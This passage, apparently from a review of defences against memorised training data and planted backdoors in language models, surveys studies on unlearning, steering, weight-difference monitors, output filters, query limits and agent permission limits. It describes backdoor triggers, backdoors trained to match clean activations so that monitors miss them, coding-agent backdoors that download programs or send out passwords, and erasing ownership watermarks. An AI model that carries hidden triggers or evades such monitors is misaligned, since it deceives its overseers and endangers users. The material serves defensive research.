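Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, try to remove backdoors whose triggers they do not know. They teach the suspect model new material, then make it unlearn that material, and report that the old backdoor disappears as well. The attack success rate fell to about 1%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 99%. They present this as an observation about backdoors planted through fine-tuning, so it may not hold for other kinds. They also say the method needs no clean reference model, but their formula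 for detecting a backdoor compares the suspect model with one.

Text that a model no longer reproduces may still be stored in its weights. In the book experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4o raised coverage to between 2.5 and more than 15 times its level in OpenAI's finished chatbot. Cooper's objection to five-word matches also applies to these multiples. The chatbot had gone through conversational training, not unlearning, so this result shows only how easily fine-tuning can undo suppression from conversational training.

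*Watch the Weights* steered models into revealing information that developers had tried to make them forget. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some did so through mechanisms resembling a backdoor, where the forbidden topic in effect acts as a trigger that makes the model perform badly. Neither study concerns the verbatim recall of books or personal records, but both are reasons to test a model again after further fine-tuning.

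Developers should retest for backdoors after fine-tuning. In *All-in-One*, an ordinary user's fine-tuning activated an attack that had been dormant in the downloaded checkpoint.

### Suppressing a flaw by steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the list of activations, d is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets how far to push h along d. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (Suri, Anand and Bhaskar, 2025) found that steering suppressed memorised literary text in Gemma, one of Google's open-weight models.

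*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The work was motivated by "abliterated" models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts over 9,000 models with that word in their names, and a backdoor could be hard to notice among the other changes to their weights.

The researchers built one steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to make a probe for sleeper agents. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. No single steering setting switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking some of them. Steering could also damage a model's written answers without lowering its multiple-choice scores, so a developer should check both.

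Mahmoud and colleagues obtained similar results with a probe built from 50 general questions. Steering along the probe's direction reduced the success of two backdoors by 38% and 44%, but reduced that of four others by at most 15%. A direction built from one backdoor's trigger reduced a different backdoor's success by 77%, but had almost no effect on the two that made the model misjudge sentiment. So a direction can be useful for detecting an active backdoor even when steering along it doesn't switch the backdoor off.

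Stopping the model may be easier than correcting it. *Watch the Weights* finds directions in the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, and raises an alarm when activations line up with one of them. It stopped up to 100% of attacks that used a trigger to bypass a model's refusals, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. The method requires the original weights but no knowledge of the trigger. An attacker might still evade this kind of monitor. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained to match a clean model's activations on poisoned prompts.

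### Controls on a model in use

An output filter compares what a model writes with a list of protected text and blocks any match above a set length. It can stop exact recitation without changing the model, but near copies get through. In the earlier example from *The Great Gatsby*, a filter that looked only for the exact 50 tokens would miss the roughly 60% of copies that differ slightly from the original. Blocking shorter matches would catch more of them, but would also block more quotations and standard phrases.

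In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data. Models still leaked training text in slightly altered form, sometimes in response to the original prompt.

A filter of this kind helps against a backdoor only if the developer already knows the target output. Companies can look for general signs of harm, such as passwords in outgoing messages, but a backdoor that inserts a common programming mistake may not show any of these.

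Limits on queries slow down extraction. In the earlier hospital example, a limit of 20 queries a day instead of 200 would reduce the employee's chance of obtaining a detail within a day from 87% to 18%, although the chance over ten days would still be 87%. Such a limit is little use against a backdoor that needs to work only once.

Restricting an agent's permissions protects against both backdoors and accidents. Many of the coding-agent backdoors make the model download and run a program. An agent on a machine that can connect only to approved servers cannot download it, and an agent without access to passwords cannot send them out. Backups limit the damage if the agent deletes files, whether because of a trigger or a misunderstood request. These controls do not stop the agent from writing insecure code that a programmer later approves. They also do little about memorised text, since it can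 still appear in the agent's answers.

The case for such limits is based mostly on reasoning about what the harmful commands need to work. The backdoor studies measured how often models issued these commands, but not how often ordinary restrictions would have contained them.

### Defences that interfere with each other

Reducing memorisation may make backdoors harder to find. Microsoft's scanner gets its candidate triggers from poisoned examples that the model has memorised. If a developer trains with differential privacy or removes memorised text through unlearning, the model may leak fewer of these examples while keeping the backdoor. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, but a cautious developer would scan a model before any unlearning and keep a copy of the original weights.

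Removing backdoors can also destroy legitimate triggers. Rachapudi and colleagues found that a standard unlearning technique, which increases the model's loss on the unwanted text, removed backdoors but corrupted the watermark that proved who owned the model. They developed a gentler technique to preserve the watermark. A thief could use the standard technique to erase evidence of ownership.

Measures against memorisation have side effects. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions often repeat across documents, so deduplication may delete the attribution and keep the content. If an output filter blocks text only because it was in the training data, users can infer that it was there, which is sensitive if the data came from a clinic.

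In the table below, "measured" means that researchers tested the defence on that flaw in at least one model. "Inferred" means that the entry follows from how the defence works.

| Defence | Memorised training data | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Measured: cut copied output by about 90% (Lee and colleagues), but leaves near copies (Shilov and colleagues) | Inferred: misses varied poisoned documents |
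| Filtering the data | Measured: a classifier can pick out many risky sequences before fine-tuning, for a developer to inspect (Borkar and colleagues) | Measured: worked in small classifiers (Wang and colleagues). Inferred: misses indirect poisoning |
| Provenance records | Inferred: show which models to test or withdraw | Inferred: reveal altered copies, but not poison that entered before the records began |
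| Differential privacy | Measured: no memorisation detected in VaultGemma | Measured: made small classifiers harder to poison. Inferred: no formal protection against 250 documents |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Untested | Measured: prevented many backdoors but not all (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
| Unlearning | Measured: removed noise from small models (Sakarvadia and colleagues). Inferred: text may return, as unlearned knowledge can | Measured: ten of eleven methods failed in a small language model (Sakarvadia and colleagues) |
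| Further clean training | Measured: removed noise from small models, slowly (Sakarvadia and colleagues) | Measured: removed some backdoors and left others |
| Steering | Measured: suppressed memorised literary text in Gemma | Measured: no better than random with a general probe direction (Harabor and colleagues) |
| Output filters | Measured: block exact copies and miss near copies | Inferred: work only if the target output is recognisable |
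| Query limits | Inferred: slow extraction | Inferred: little effect |
| Limits on an agent's permissions | Inferred: little effect on what the user sees | Inferred: contain harmful commands, but not insecure code |
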